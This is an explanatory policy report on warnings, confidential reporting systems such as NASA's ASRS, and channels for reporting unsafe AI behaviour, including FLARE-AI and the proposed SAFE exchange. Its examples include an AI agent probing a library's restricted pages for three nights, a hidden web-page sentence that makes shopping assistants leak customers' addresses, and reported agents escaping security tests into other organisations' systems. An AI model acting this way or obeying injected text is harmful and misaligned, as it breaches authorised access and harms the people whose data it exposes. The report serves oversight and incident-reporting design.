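A warning can leave the authority with more resources to pursue a determined violator, even if it never changes his mind. Nyborg and Telle (2003) made this argument with a mathematical model in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*. They had noticed that when Norway's pollution authority found a violation, it almost always gave the firm a second chance. It sent the firm a letter describing the violation and the possible sanctions, and normally prosecuted only if the firm still failed to comply. Most firms complied, and the authority hardly ever used its harshest penalties. This was puzzling because a firm that expects a second chance seems to have no reason to comply before the letter arrives.

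Nyborg and Telle's explanation rests on the cost of prosecution. To see how it works, take an invented regulator that can afford 10 prosecutions a year. Each one ends in a penalty of 50, while complying with the rule costs a firm 10 a year. The regulator knows which firms are in violation and picks its 10 cases from them at random. If there are n violators, and n is at least 10, each can expect to pay

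expected penalty = 50 × 10/n = 500/n.

Complying costs 10. The expected penalty for violating is 20 with 25 violators, 10 with 50, and 5 with 100, so violating costs the same as complying when there are 50 violators and less when there are 100.

Now suppose that 20 firms a year violate the rule by accident, perhaps because an employee forgot a safety check. If the regulator treats them like deliberate violators, they join the pool from which it draws its 10 cases. Deliberate violation then becomes profitable once more than 30 firms do it, because the pool exceeds 50. If the regulator starts with warnings and the 20 accidental violators correct their mistakes, only firms that ignore the warning remain in the pool. Deliberate violation is then profitable only if more than 50 firms do it. The warnings raise this threshold without a higher penalty or more prosecutions.

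Beyond the threshold, violations spread quickly because each firm that stops complying lowers the expected penalty for the others. Nyborg and Telle call this losing control. If all the firms in an industry of 1,000 end up in violation, the regulator would need more than 200 prosecutions a year to make compliance the cheaper choice again. In one of their examples, a budget of just over 10,000 dollars keeps 1,000 firms compliant, but restoring compliance after a collapse takes more than 10 million.

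In Nyborg and Telle's model, accidents alone can cause the collapse. All managers want to comply as long as last year's penalty was higher than the cost of compliance, but each firm has a small chance of violating by mistake. Their example has 1,000 firms, a compliance cost of 20,000 dollars and a budget of 100,000 dollars, where each dollar spent on a prosecution brings two dollars of penalty. Violating then costs a firm less than complying once there are more than 10 violators. If each firm has a 0.8 percent chance of a mistake, eight firms violate in an average year, and the chance of more than 10 in a given year is 18 percent. Over 15 years the regulator has less than a 5 percent chance of keeping control.

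With warnings, a firm faces prosecution only if it makes a mistake and then makes another when trying to correct it. The chance of that is 0.8 percent of 0.8 percent, or 0.0064 percent. The regulator would lose control only if more than 10 firms did this in the same year, which has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻²¹.

The invented example agrees with the paper on the main point. In both, the total number of violators at which violation starts to pay is the same with and without warnings. It stays at 50 in the example, and warnings merely stop the accidental violators from counting towards it. The example does simplify the paper in three ways:

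- Nyborg and Telle's regulator prosecutes every violator and obtains smaller penalties as its budget thins out, whereas the invented one imposes full penalties on 10 firms chosen at random. A firm that cares only about its average cost will see no difference.
- In the paper all managers make the same choice, so there is no fixed group of deliberate violators among honest firms.
- In the example every accidental violator corrects its mistake. With 1,000 firms, 20 accidents a year means an error rate of 2 percent, and by the paper's logic 2 percent of the 20 would fail again. That leaves 0.4 firms on average, so the threshold for deliberate violators would be just under 50.

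Nyborg and Telle also make some strong assumptions. In their model, the regulator inspects every firm in every period, never misses a violation, and can issue warnings at no cost. The risk of a mistake is fixed, so firms do not grow careless when they know that a warning will come first. A firm that complies only after a warning has to pay extra to prove it. If the proof costs 2 in the invented example, waiting for the warning costs 12 and complying at once costs 10, so no firm gains by waiting.

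They caution that their conclusions may not hold if violations are hard to detect, or if firms can switch compliance on and off at little cost. Both conditions apply to speeding. Only the second applies to driving without insurance, because cameras make it easy to detect, but a keeper can save on premiums by waiting for a letter before buying a policy. The model therefore explains Tutelage's success poorly, and the large number of honest oversights explains it better.

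### Does everyone get one free violation?

One objection to warnings is that people can violate a rule once without penalty if they know the first violation always brings only a warning. The keeper who saves on premiums is an example.

Mungan (2013), in *Optimal Warning Strategies*, accepts that warnings have this drawback and asks when they are still worth using. In his model, some people do not know that an act is illegal, and they commit it because they see no risk. If the authorities catch them, a warning teaches them the law as well as a fine does. A fine also deters people who already know the law, but someone who did not know will probably think the fine unfair and trust the authorities less.

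The best policy depends on how much harm the act does and how many people don't know the rule. If the harm is small and many people don't know the rule, the authorities should warn every first offender, even though everyone who knows the rule and gains from breaking it will then break it once. If the harm is large and nearly everyone knows the rule, they should warn nobody.

In between, they should warn some first offenders and fine others for the same act. Suppose the police catch half of all offenders, warn six in ten of those they catch for the first time, and fine the rest 100. Someone who knows the law then faces an expected fine of 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 for a first offence. He will go ahead if he would gain 30 from the act, but not if he would gain only 15. Warning only some first offenders therefore deters some first offences but not all, and it treats people differently for the same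 conduct.

Mungan sees no reason to be lenient with repeat offenders, because they have already learned the law from a warning or fine. He would set their fine at the harm divided by the chance of catching them. If an act does 100 of harm and the police catch one offender in four, the fine would be 400, and an offender would on average pay for the harm he does. The model also implies that warnings become less useful as a rule gets older and better known.

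A warning is also less lenient if it brings closer scrutiny. In *The use of warnings when intended and measured emissions differ* (Rousseau, 2005), a firm's chance of inspection rises after its first violation, whether it received a fine or a warning. In the paper's numerical illustration, the chance doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The paper also cites evidence that Canadian inspectors used past warnings to decide which firms to visit.

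Rousseau is mainly concerned with wrongful accusations. In the illustration, firms may emit up to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but one measurement in five comes out 10 percent too high. A firm that emits exactly 100 tonnes may therefore be measured at 110 and wrongly fined. To be safe, firms that can reduce their emissions cheaply will go down to about 91 tonnes, which is more than the law requires. If the inspector warns first offenders who measure between 100 and 110 tonnes and fines only those above 110, these firms no longer need the safety margin. But some firms with higher costs, which would have obeyed the limit under fines alone, will now go slightly over it, because the warning again allows them a free violation, though only a small one.

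An outsider's report carries the same risk of error, perhaps a greater one. If a volunteer misreads a number plate, the warning letter goes to someone who wasn't there. Reading it takes that person a few minutes, while an automatic fine would have done them much more harm. Rousseau's reasoning suggests using warnings for first reports from outsiders, even if this protects some guilty people.

Evidence suggests that penalties themselves matter to drivers. Queensland raised its penalties for several traffic offences in July 2022, and *Evaluation of increased penalties for high risk driving offences in Queensland, Australia* (Baldock, Mackenzie and Wilson, 2026) found that rates of speeding and red-light running fell. The fall began when the government announced the new penalties, before anyone had to pay them. Something else may have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that drivers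 respond to news of a credible threat. A warning letter can deliver such news. If drivers learned that no penalty ever followed, the letters would presumably lose some of their effect, much as companies had less reason to confess to environmental violations when they did not expect an inspection.

Savigar-Shaw and Wells put more weight on the chance of detection, which research has found to be the strongest deterrent to illegal driving. They recommend that the police use letters to tell drivers how many ways they can now be spotted, including by other motorists' cameras, and that a repeat offence may lead to a visit. They also point to research suggesting that drivers grow bolder when an offence gets no response. If the police would otherwise have ignored a violation, sending no letter also leaves it unpunished, and this remains true however often a driver offends.

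An authority can limit people to one free violation only if it can recognise a second violation by the same person. Speedwatch can count up to three offences by the same car because the number plate stays the same. The operator of the agent at the library could start again from another rented machine the next night and look like a first offender. The authority might send the same person three warnings at three addresses and never issue a final one.

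### When a first offence is too harmful for a warning

A warning can only influence later behaviour, so the harm from the first violation has to be tolerable. Mungan gives murder and rape as examples of acts for which no authority issues warnings. Everyone knows they are illegal, so a warning would give no new information, and the harm is immense.

All the warning schemes in this section make exceptions for serious cases. Norway's pollution authority gave no second chance for extraordinarily severe violations. If a vehicle lacks all three of insurance, road tax and a valid safety test, Tutelage sends no letter and puts it straight on the list for officers to stop. Devon and Cornwall's officers need not wait for a third recording if the first speed was high enough for a court summons. In Rousseau's model, a large excess brings an immediate fine.

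These exceptions have different justifications. Extreme speed threatens serious harm on that same journey. Three missing documents are hard to explain as an honest oversight, and a large excess over an emission limit is unlikely to be a measurement error. An authority that answers outsiders' reports could reasonably skip the warning for any of these reasons, but it would first need better evidence than a single report, because a mistaken response does more harm the more severe it is.

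By these standards, a warning was a reasonable response to the library agent, which took nothing. If it had copied the borrowers' records, a letter asking the operator to take more care would have come too late to protect the borrowers. Someone would have had to stop the agent first, though whether the operator knew what it was doing would still have mattered later, in deciding on a penalty.

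## How can a monitor pass its findings to a separate authority?

A monitor can share lessons with an authority without naming anyone, name people only in serious cases, or share everything it has recorded on the understanding that the authority will normally start with a warning. American aviation relies heavily on the first approach, and pilots and others have filed more than 2.3 million reports under it. With this approach, the regulator gives up the chance to warn or punish people based on their reports, and the body that collects the reports cannot make the regulator act on them.

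This arrangement suits people who report their own mistakes better than it suits outsiders, because an outsider usually wants somebody to tell the accountable party to stop.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

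The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the next spring. Within months it decided that NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines or pilots, should take in the reports. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency expected to receive more information because NASA could keep everyone in a report anonymous. The FAA agreed to fund the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

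The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots. NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

An independent monitor would be in the same position as NASA, between the people who saw something and the authority that could punish what they saw. Strictly speaking, NASA is a receiving body rather than a monitor, because it does not watch aircraft itself.

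### What happens to a report

Anyone, including bystanders, may file a report, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, a page for drone operators. Over 99 percent of reports now arrive electronically. Reporters enter their name and contact details in an identification strip at the top of the form and describe the event below it.

Two analysts screen each report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within five working days, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA. It sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. NASA doesn't remove names from either kind of report, and it tells people not to use the system for them.

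The analysts remove the names from everything else. When they spot an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, leaving out identifying details. They combine reports of the same event, choose some for closer analysis, and may phone a reporter to clarify a point. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date and time, and destroys the original report. A version without names may go into a public database. NASA no longer knows who wrote a report after returning the strip, so ASRS reports that were confidential at first become anonymous.

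NASA also deletes the names of companies and other people mentioned in a report (NASA, 2021), so a bystander who reports a careless pilot protects his identity as well as her own.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in the whole of 2023. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the February reports, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302 and controllers 266. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

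The alerts can lead to quick repairs without anyone needing to know a pilot's name. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and set a date to correct them.

### What the waiver covers

A pilot who reports his own violation to NASA can also escape a penalty for it. The FAA will neither fine him nor suspend his certificate if he meets four conditions:

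- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that he lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when he learned of it or should have done.

The returned strip is his proof. Since NASA keeps no copy, the FAA cannot find out from NASA whether he reported anything.

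Suppose a pilot strays 500 feet below his assigned altitude and reports it to NASA four days later. The FAA may not use his report, or anything it learns from the report, to take action against him. But a controller also saw the deviation on radar, and the FAA can open a case on that evidence. It may well find that he broke the altitude rule, and that finding will stand, but he pays nothing once he shows the strip proving he filed the report. If he does the same thing three years later, the wording of the waiver rule suggests that the earlier finding would disqualify him from the waiver.

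The waiver works much like a warning for a pilot the FAA has caught by other means. Like Denmark's 72-hour limit, it also gives pilots a particular reason to report when they suspect someone else noticed the violation. Pilots often file reports to get the waiver, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an American pilots' association. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

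For an outsider, who needs no waiver, the choice of which body to tell matters most. If a bystander reports a drone near a runway only to NASA, the FAA will learn at most that somebody flew a drone there. If she tells the FAA directly, it can look for the operator.

### Seven choices in designing a channel

ASRS combines several decisions that a designer could make separately. Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, and the table shows where ASRS falls on each.

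| Dimension | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Safety learning |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Anyone may submit; NASA receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
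| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential until NASA returns the strip |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, information disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a public database and research |

In this scheme, a hazard is a condition of the system itself, such as an AI model's tendency to work around refusals. A situation arises when the hazard combines with outside conditions, for example when someone gives the model internet access.

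The choices constrain one another. Because learning and accountability call for opposite designs, Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both.

Wei and Heim's nine industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Regulators in these industries generally receive reports from citizens, third parties and product users, as well as the reports that companies must make by law. Bodies without regulatory power mostly take reports from companies and their employees, and their systems are generally non-punitive. Outsiders therefore usually report to a regulator, whereas ASRS reports go to a body without regulatory power. Wei and Heim cite some evidence for the usual practice, from research in which public reports to regulators improved product safety. They expect the benefit to be greater where the regulator can take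 enforcement action.

However, a regulator has some reason not to invite reports of danger, because they may suggest that it has done its job badly. This reason is weaker for a body without regulatory duties.

The nine industries also show that an independent recipient is not enough to make a reporting system succeed. NASA runs a system similar to ASRS for American railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. NASA receives the reports in both systems, so its independence alone cannot explain why ASRS did so much better. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA's early effort to involve the aviation industry in the design. An independent recipient is not always necessary either, since Danish pilots and controllers report to the regulator itself under a law that protects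 them.

A separate recipient can also serve only to forward reports. The National Response Center, which the US Coast Guard runs, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and sends each to the agency responsible, so callers do not need to know which agency that is.

### Three ways to hand over findings

Suppose an independent body has received the librarian's log of the AI agent that tried to get into the closed pages, and now has to decide what to give an authority.

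If the monitor passes on only lessons without names, the authority learns that an agent has been probing a library's accounts and adjusting to the error messages. The authority can then advise other libraries to check their defences and ask developers to look for the same behaviour in their models. It cannot warn the operator, because the monitor would have to delete anything that might identify them, including the address of the rented machine.

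The body might instead name the accountable party only in serious cases. NASA does this with crimes and accidents, and the Swedish health board did something similar when it sent a few reports to a disciplinary board. The authority can then investigate the worst conduct, while most people who report minor mistakes keep their protection. But the authority could rarely issue warnings, because a warning suits a minor first violation, and reports of minor violations reach the authority without names. The independent body would have to send the warnings itself, and keep a record of them to recognise a second violation.

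The arrangement also depends on what counts as serious. An accident is fairly easy to recognise, but the agent at the library did no damage, though it might have done a great deal. Analysts could disagree about whether that case was trivial or an attempted break-in.

Under full referral, the monitor gives the authority the log, the machine's address and the times of the requests, and the authority presumes that a warning will be enough. In England, volunteers who record speeding drivers pass their records to the police on similar terms. The authority can ask the hosting company for help, compare the case with others and send the operator a warning, or do more if the evidence proves serious.

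The drawback is that the accountable party has to trust the authority's leniency. A new director could abandon the presumption while the names were still on file. That risk might well deter a pilot from reporting himself, but it gives the librarian little reason to keep quiet. Full referral therefore suits outsiders' reports better than confessions, unless a law makes the promise of leniency binding.

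An authority can use more than one of these arrangements at once. The FAA supports ASRS and also invites aircraft manufacturers to tell it directly when they may have broken its rules, as its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes.

### Lost evidence and late warnings

NASA destroys its original reports, which protects reporters from any later demand for their names. But investigators cannot go back to the pilot who first noticed a hazard if it later causes an accident. NASA also cannot tell whether the same pilot has made the same mistake repeatedly.

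NASA could keep the names under seal, but prosecutors and people bringing lawsuits might then ask for them. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes a system modelled on ASRS that NASA helped build for US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, where a federal statute protected the data from legal discovery. A monitor without such a law protects names most reliably by not holding them.

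Full referral preserves the evidence, but that helps only if someone uses it in time. When no one does, accidents can still happen, as on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. A year later, the head of the NTSB told Congress that several reporting systems, including ASRS, had already held accounts of close calls between helicopters and airliners there (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). In one report, quoted by Good Morning America, a captain had called the airport "probably the most dangerous airport in the United States".

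Pilots filed 85 reports of the close calls through a programme for airline staff between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year. Radar data from 2018 to 2025 show that helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an aeroplane an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. The two counts use different definitions and cover different periods, but voluntary reports probably captured only a fraction of these events.

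When an airliner's collision-avoidance system orders its pilots to climb or descend because of another aircraft, the other crew may never find out unless they have the same system. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft had been setting off these orders. One operator changed its procedures once it learned this, without needing a penalty, though a single operator is not much evidence. Letters work on drivers who are uninsured through an honest oversight for much the same reason.

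The Army could not have learned about the problem from its own pilots' reports, because the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. The NTSB found a generally non-punitive climate in the helicopter units, so the absence of punishment had not been enough to produce reports. The investigators did not establish why the pilots had filed none.

NASA's practice of deleting names did not cause this failure. The FAA had radar records but no established process for telling people they had been involved in a close call. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, often reviewed its crews' collision-avoidance orders several months late and relied on others to identify the second aircraft, which can be difficult after months or years. Homendy reports that the NTSB has recommended a process for notifying those involved while the data still exist.

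In the library agent's case, the equivalent evidence would be the hosting company's records of who rented the machine. ASRS hides both the reporter and the accountable party, but a separate receiving body could hide only the reporter, by withholding the librarian's name and still forwarding the machine's address on the same day.

### When monitors depend on those they watch

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization runs the control tower at Reagan National and also reviewed evidence about the safety of the traffic there. ARIA, a computer system that uses objective criteria to look for potentially dangerous traffic, flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period.

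Homendy describes their reviews as subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken the rules. Pilots near the airport often had permission to keep clear of each other by sight, so presumably two aircraft could pass dangerously close without anyone breaking a rule. Reviewers who look for violations can miss such a hazard. This is a reason to keep learning separate from enforcement, in addition to the reporter's fear of punishment.

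After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of FAA controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior managers did not explain why it wasn't adopted. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations in its finding of probable cause. The FAA had set up an office in 2004 to oversee its air traffic division independently, but that did not prevent the failure.

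NASA is more independent, but it could not have forced a change either. ASRS has no authority to correct a hazard. Connell, who worked on the system at NASA, explains that it does not demand corrective action or check whether anyone has taken it. She thinks any appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. NASA keeps their trust partly by staying out of disputes about what the FAA should do.

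NASA also depends on the FAA for money, and the FAA runs the control towers that some of the reports concern. Nothing in the record suggests that this has softened NASA's alerts. The employment rules for NASA's analysts guard against influence from airlines and the FAA, but they do not protect the budget.

The railway system depended even more on the companies it covered, because they could leave. A monitor in that position has a reason to avoid offending them, and evaluators who work inside AI companies would face a similar problem if the companies could end their access. The risk is greatest when the monitor decides which cases are serious enough to refer by name, since a company can then press it to call a case minor. Under full referral the authority decides instead, so a company has less to gain by pressing the monitor. At Reagan National, the reviewers with that task let all 874 events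 through.

One remedy is to let outsiders see the same data. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define objectively when two aircraft are too close, and to publish a database of such encounters and where they happen. According to ARIA data, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. With a public database, airlines, helicopter operators and journalists could have seen figures like that before the collision, however the FAA's reviewers had classified the individual events.

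## Where can an outsider report unsafe AI behaviour today?

An outsider can report a flaw in an AI model to its developer, to a security organisation that alerts the companies affected, or to a public database. Reports usually lead to a repair or a database entry, not a penalty. But a developer's reporting form is useful only to someone who knows who made the model, and developers seem to share few reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

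In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. Companies would use it mainly to report themselves, and reporting would not protect them from penalties.

### Twelve reporting systems

Software companies have handled outsiders' reports through coordinated vulnerability disclosure for about three decades. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before the public learns of it. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' repairs. The practice doesn't require regulators to threaten fines, although a company that expects the flaw to become public is still under some pressure to fix it.

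AI developers and others have set up similar channels for AI. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them, using forms they accessed between July 2025 and January 2026. Three accept anonymous reports, nine provide a way to make the flaw public, and eight have procedures for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations.

| Reporting system | AI systems covered | Anonymous reports | Way to make flaws public | Shares or coordinates | Fields in the form (required) |
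|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9–20 (5) |
| Google, AI security form | Google's | No | Yes | Yes | 10–12 (8–9) |
| OpenAI, content form | OpenAI's | No | No | No | 12–15 (6–9) |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | No | Yes | Yes | 7 (4) |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23–29 (13) |
| CISA | Any | No | No | Yes | 28–45 (18–20) |
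| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | No | Yes | 53 (15) |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | No | Yes | No | 13–19 (6) |
| 0DIN | Any | No | Yes | Yes | 10 (9) |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | Yes | No | 19 (7) |
| AIAAIC Repository | Any | No | Yes | No | 10 (9) |
| OECD framework | Any | No | Yes | Yes | 29 (7) |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run reporting programmes for others. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software makers handle security flaws. CISA is the American government's cybersecurity agency, and MITRE is a non-profit research organisation. 0DIN belongs to Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has designed a common form that some countries use internally, but it has not opened the form to the public.

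A much longer form may collect only somewhat more information. MITRE's form has 53 fields covering 19 kinds of information, such as how to reproduce the flaw and whom it affects, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields covering 11. Longpre and colleagues think that short forms bring in more reports, but that most forms leave out details developers need to fix the flaw. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it both on Anthropic's website and in other companies' products. A developer that learns only the model's name may not be able to find the flaw.

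Having a procedure for sharing reports also doesn't mean that they are shared widely. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same technique would probably work on the competitors' models, so the person who found the flaw has to tell each company herself. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many people who discover a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, simply post it on social media.

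Reports about AI are also harder to check than reports about ordinary software, because a model may respond differently to the same request each time. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 50 attempts, a developer who tries the request 10 times has about an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may conclude that the reporter was mistaken. An outsider who reports directly to a developer has to accept that developer's verdict. At a trial held at DEF CON, a hacker convention, participants had to submit statistically valid evidence of a flaw, and an independent panel settled disputes about it.

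The librarian whose website an unknown agent probed for three nights doesn't know whose model the agent used, so she can't sensibly choose among the four developers' forms. The other eight channels cover any AI system, but several don't fit her case. The AI Incident Database, for instance, collects incidents that the news media have covered. The AI Vulnerability Database or the AIAAIC Repository might record what she saw, and researchers could learn from it. But neither has a process for passing reports on, so the agent's operator would probably never hear from either.

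### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting form that should eventually let a single report reach every organisation concerned. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers test early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Filing a report takes eight steps, and most questions appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant.

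Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that, when hidden in a web page, makes an AI shopping assistant send the customer's home address to a stranger. The trick works on assistants from three developers, but so far nobody has used it to harm anyone.

She first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers are no, yes and no, so her report becomes a vulnerability report. If someone had already exploited the trick, it would be a security incident. A flaw that has caused no harm and that an attacker couldn't use counts as a hazard.

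She then enters the affected systems and, if she wishes, her contact details. She describes the flaw and the harm it could do, choosing from increasingly specific lists. If she selects psychological harm, for example, she can then choose harassment or intimidation. FLARE-AI also displays the usage policies of the products she has named, so she can check whether the assistants' behaviour violates one. Only six fields are compulsory, though a full report may have up to 30.

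In the final step, she downloads the report in a format that other organisations' software can read. She also sees a list of suggested recipients, which in this case would probably include the three developers, a security organisation and one or more databases. She decides which of them should get the report.

FLARE-AI cannot yet send reports directly to most organisations. When the demonstration version came out on 1 July 2026, only a few had agreed to receive them. For the others, the researcher gets the list and the file and has to send the file herself. She still saves time, because she writes the report once, and a separate page describes 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or leads to faster repairs.

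FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so attackers have no central collection of unrepaired flaws to break into. But unlike NASA, it has no analysts who combine several accounts of the same event. If three people use FLARE-AI to report the same flaw to three different developers, the connection may go unnoticed.

The librarian could use FLARE-AI, but its suggestions depend on what the reporter enters, so it cannot suggest a developer if her report names no model. She could still send her account to a security organisation or a database, though the process would not identify the operator for her.

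### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher often has to make an AI model misbehave to show that it is unsafe, and the developer's terms of use may forbid this. The developer could close her account or sue her. American copyright law is another risk because it restricts breaking the technical locks on protected works, and the exemptions for research are limited.

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules. In 2024, several of FLARE-AI's designers proposed that AI developers make this promise and also agree not to suspend the researchers' accounts. Protecting researchers from lawsuits would not help much if the developer could still end their research by closing their accounts.

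A safe harbour resembles the aviation waiver because it covers something the reporter did herself, in this case testing the model. But the aviation waiver comes from a regulator, whereas a safe harbour comes from the company whose product the researcher is criticising, and that company can decide which kinds of criticism to protect.

Developers have done more to welcome reports about security than about other problems. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and Anthropic runs one by invitation. Effective programmes have written rules on what counts as good-faith research, so researchers who follow them have some assurance that their work will be treated that way. But many AI programmes exclude problems such as bias and misinformation. Google distinguishes four kinds of attack that manipulate a model through its instructions, and only three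 qualify for its security programme.

Somebody who studies an excluded problem presumably has less written protection than somebody who steals a model's data to prove it can be done. It is unclear how many developers have extended protection to safety research in general. Longpre and colleagues still called safe harbours essential in 2026, which suggests they did not consider the matter settled.

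No developer can promise a reporter immunity from prosecution. The clearest case is an image generator that produces child sexual abuse material. Possessing the images can be a crime even if the researcher only wanted to document the fault, and so can sending them to the developer. Of the 12 forms in the survey, only the AI Incident Database's had guidance on this. FLARE-AI ends the normal process as soon as a reporter says that such material is involved, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

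None of this need worry the librarian much. She did not test anything, and her evidence consists of entries in her own server's log.

### Accounts that people have already made public

The Loss of Control Observatory gathers public accounts of AI systems misbehaving, and counted more than 300 in July 2026. People can contribute to a project like this just by describing in public what happened, without having to find the right form or think of themselves as reporters.

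Such a count is a poor measure of how often AI systems misbehave. Like the number of Danish controllers' reports, it can rise simply because people report more of what happens. It also depends on how many of the public accounts the collectors find.

This could easily have happened in July 2026, when news that AI agents had broken into an outside company's systems may have prompted people to describe experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The systems may also have become worse, or more people may have been using them. A single total isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

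The missing accounts probably also differ from the published ones. A programmer whose AI agent deletes his files is likely to post about it, but a company whose agent has copied a customer's records has strong reasons to keep quiet. Some victims will not realise that an AI system was involved. Public accounts may also include false reports, since users can mistake an ordinary software fault for deliberate deception, and screenshots are easy to fake. These accounts are therefore more useful for identifying kinds of misbehaviour than for estimating how common each kind is.

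Developers, researchers and officials can all read such a collection, but an entry does not oblige any of them to act, and the system's operator may never see it. For a collection to work as a reporting channel, someone would have to pass the most serious accounts to the developers or operators concerned. A person who posts a complaint on social media has no reason to expect an answer.

### What SAFE would require

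SAFE relies mainly on companies that know what their own agents have done. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published the SAFE draft on 4 August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from security tests and entered other organisations' systems. The draft proposes analysis "focused on learning rather than blame", according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, is managing the consultation.

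Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that members would have to report:

- An AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company that mistook a real website for a simulated one would still have to report what its agent did there.

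One weakness of the rule on probing is that it applies only once the operator suspects something, so an operator that never looks at its agent's records may have nothing to report. The agent at the library tried the closed pages for three nights without getting in. If its operator slept through the attempts and never checked the records, they might count as a near miss at most.

Members would have to preserve the instructions (prompts) the agent received, its step-by-step record, its use of software tools, and the accounts and permissions it had. Investigators need this material because an agent's final action often won't show why it acted. For example, if an agent entered a private server, the right fix depends on whether a person told it to, it misread the limits of its task, or it found a password and tried it.

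Cybersecurity Dive and Axios report the proposed deadlines. The last column of the table applies them to an invented company that learned on Thursday, 1 October 2026, that its agent had copied customer records from another firm. It assumes that every period starts that day.

| What the company must do | Time allowed | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | 1 October |
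| Tell customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 4 October |
| Send a confidential first report to SAFE | Four business days | 7 October |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | 31 October |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 30 December |

SAFE would then look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend security measures against them. It might also publish tests and detection rules for other organisations to use.

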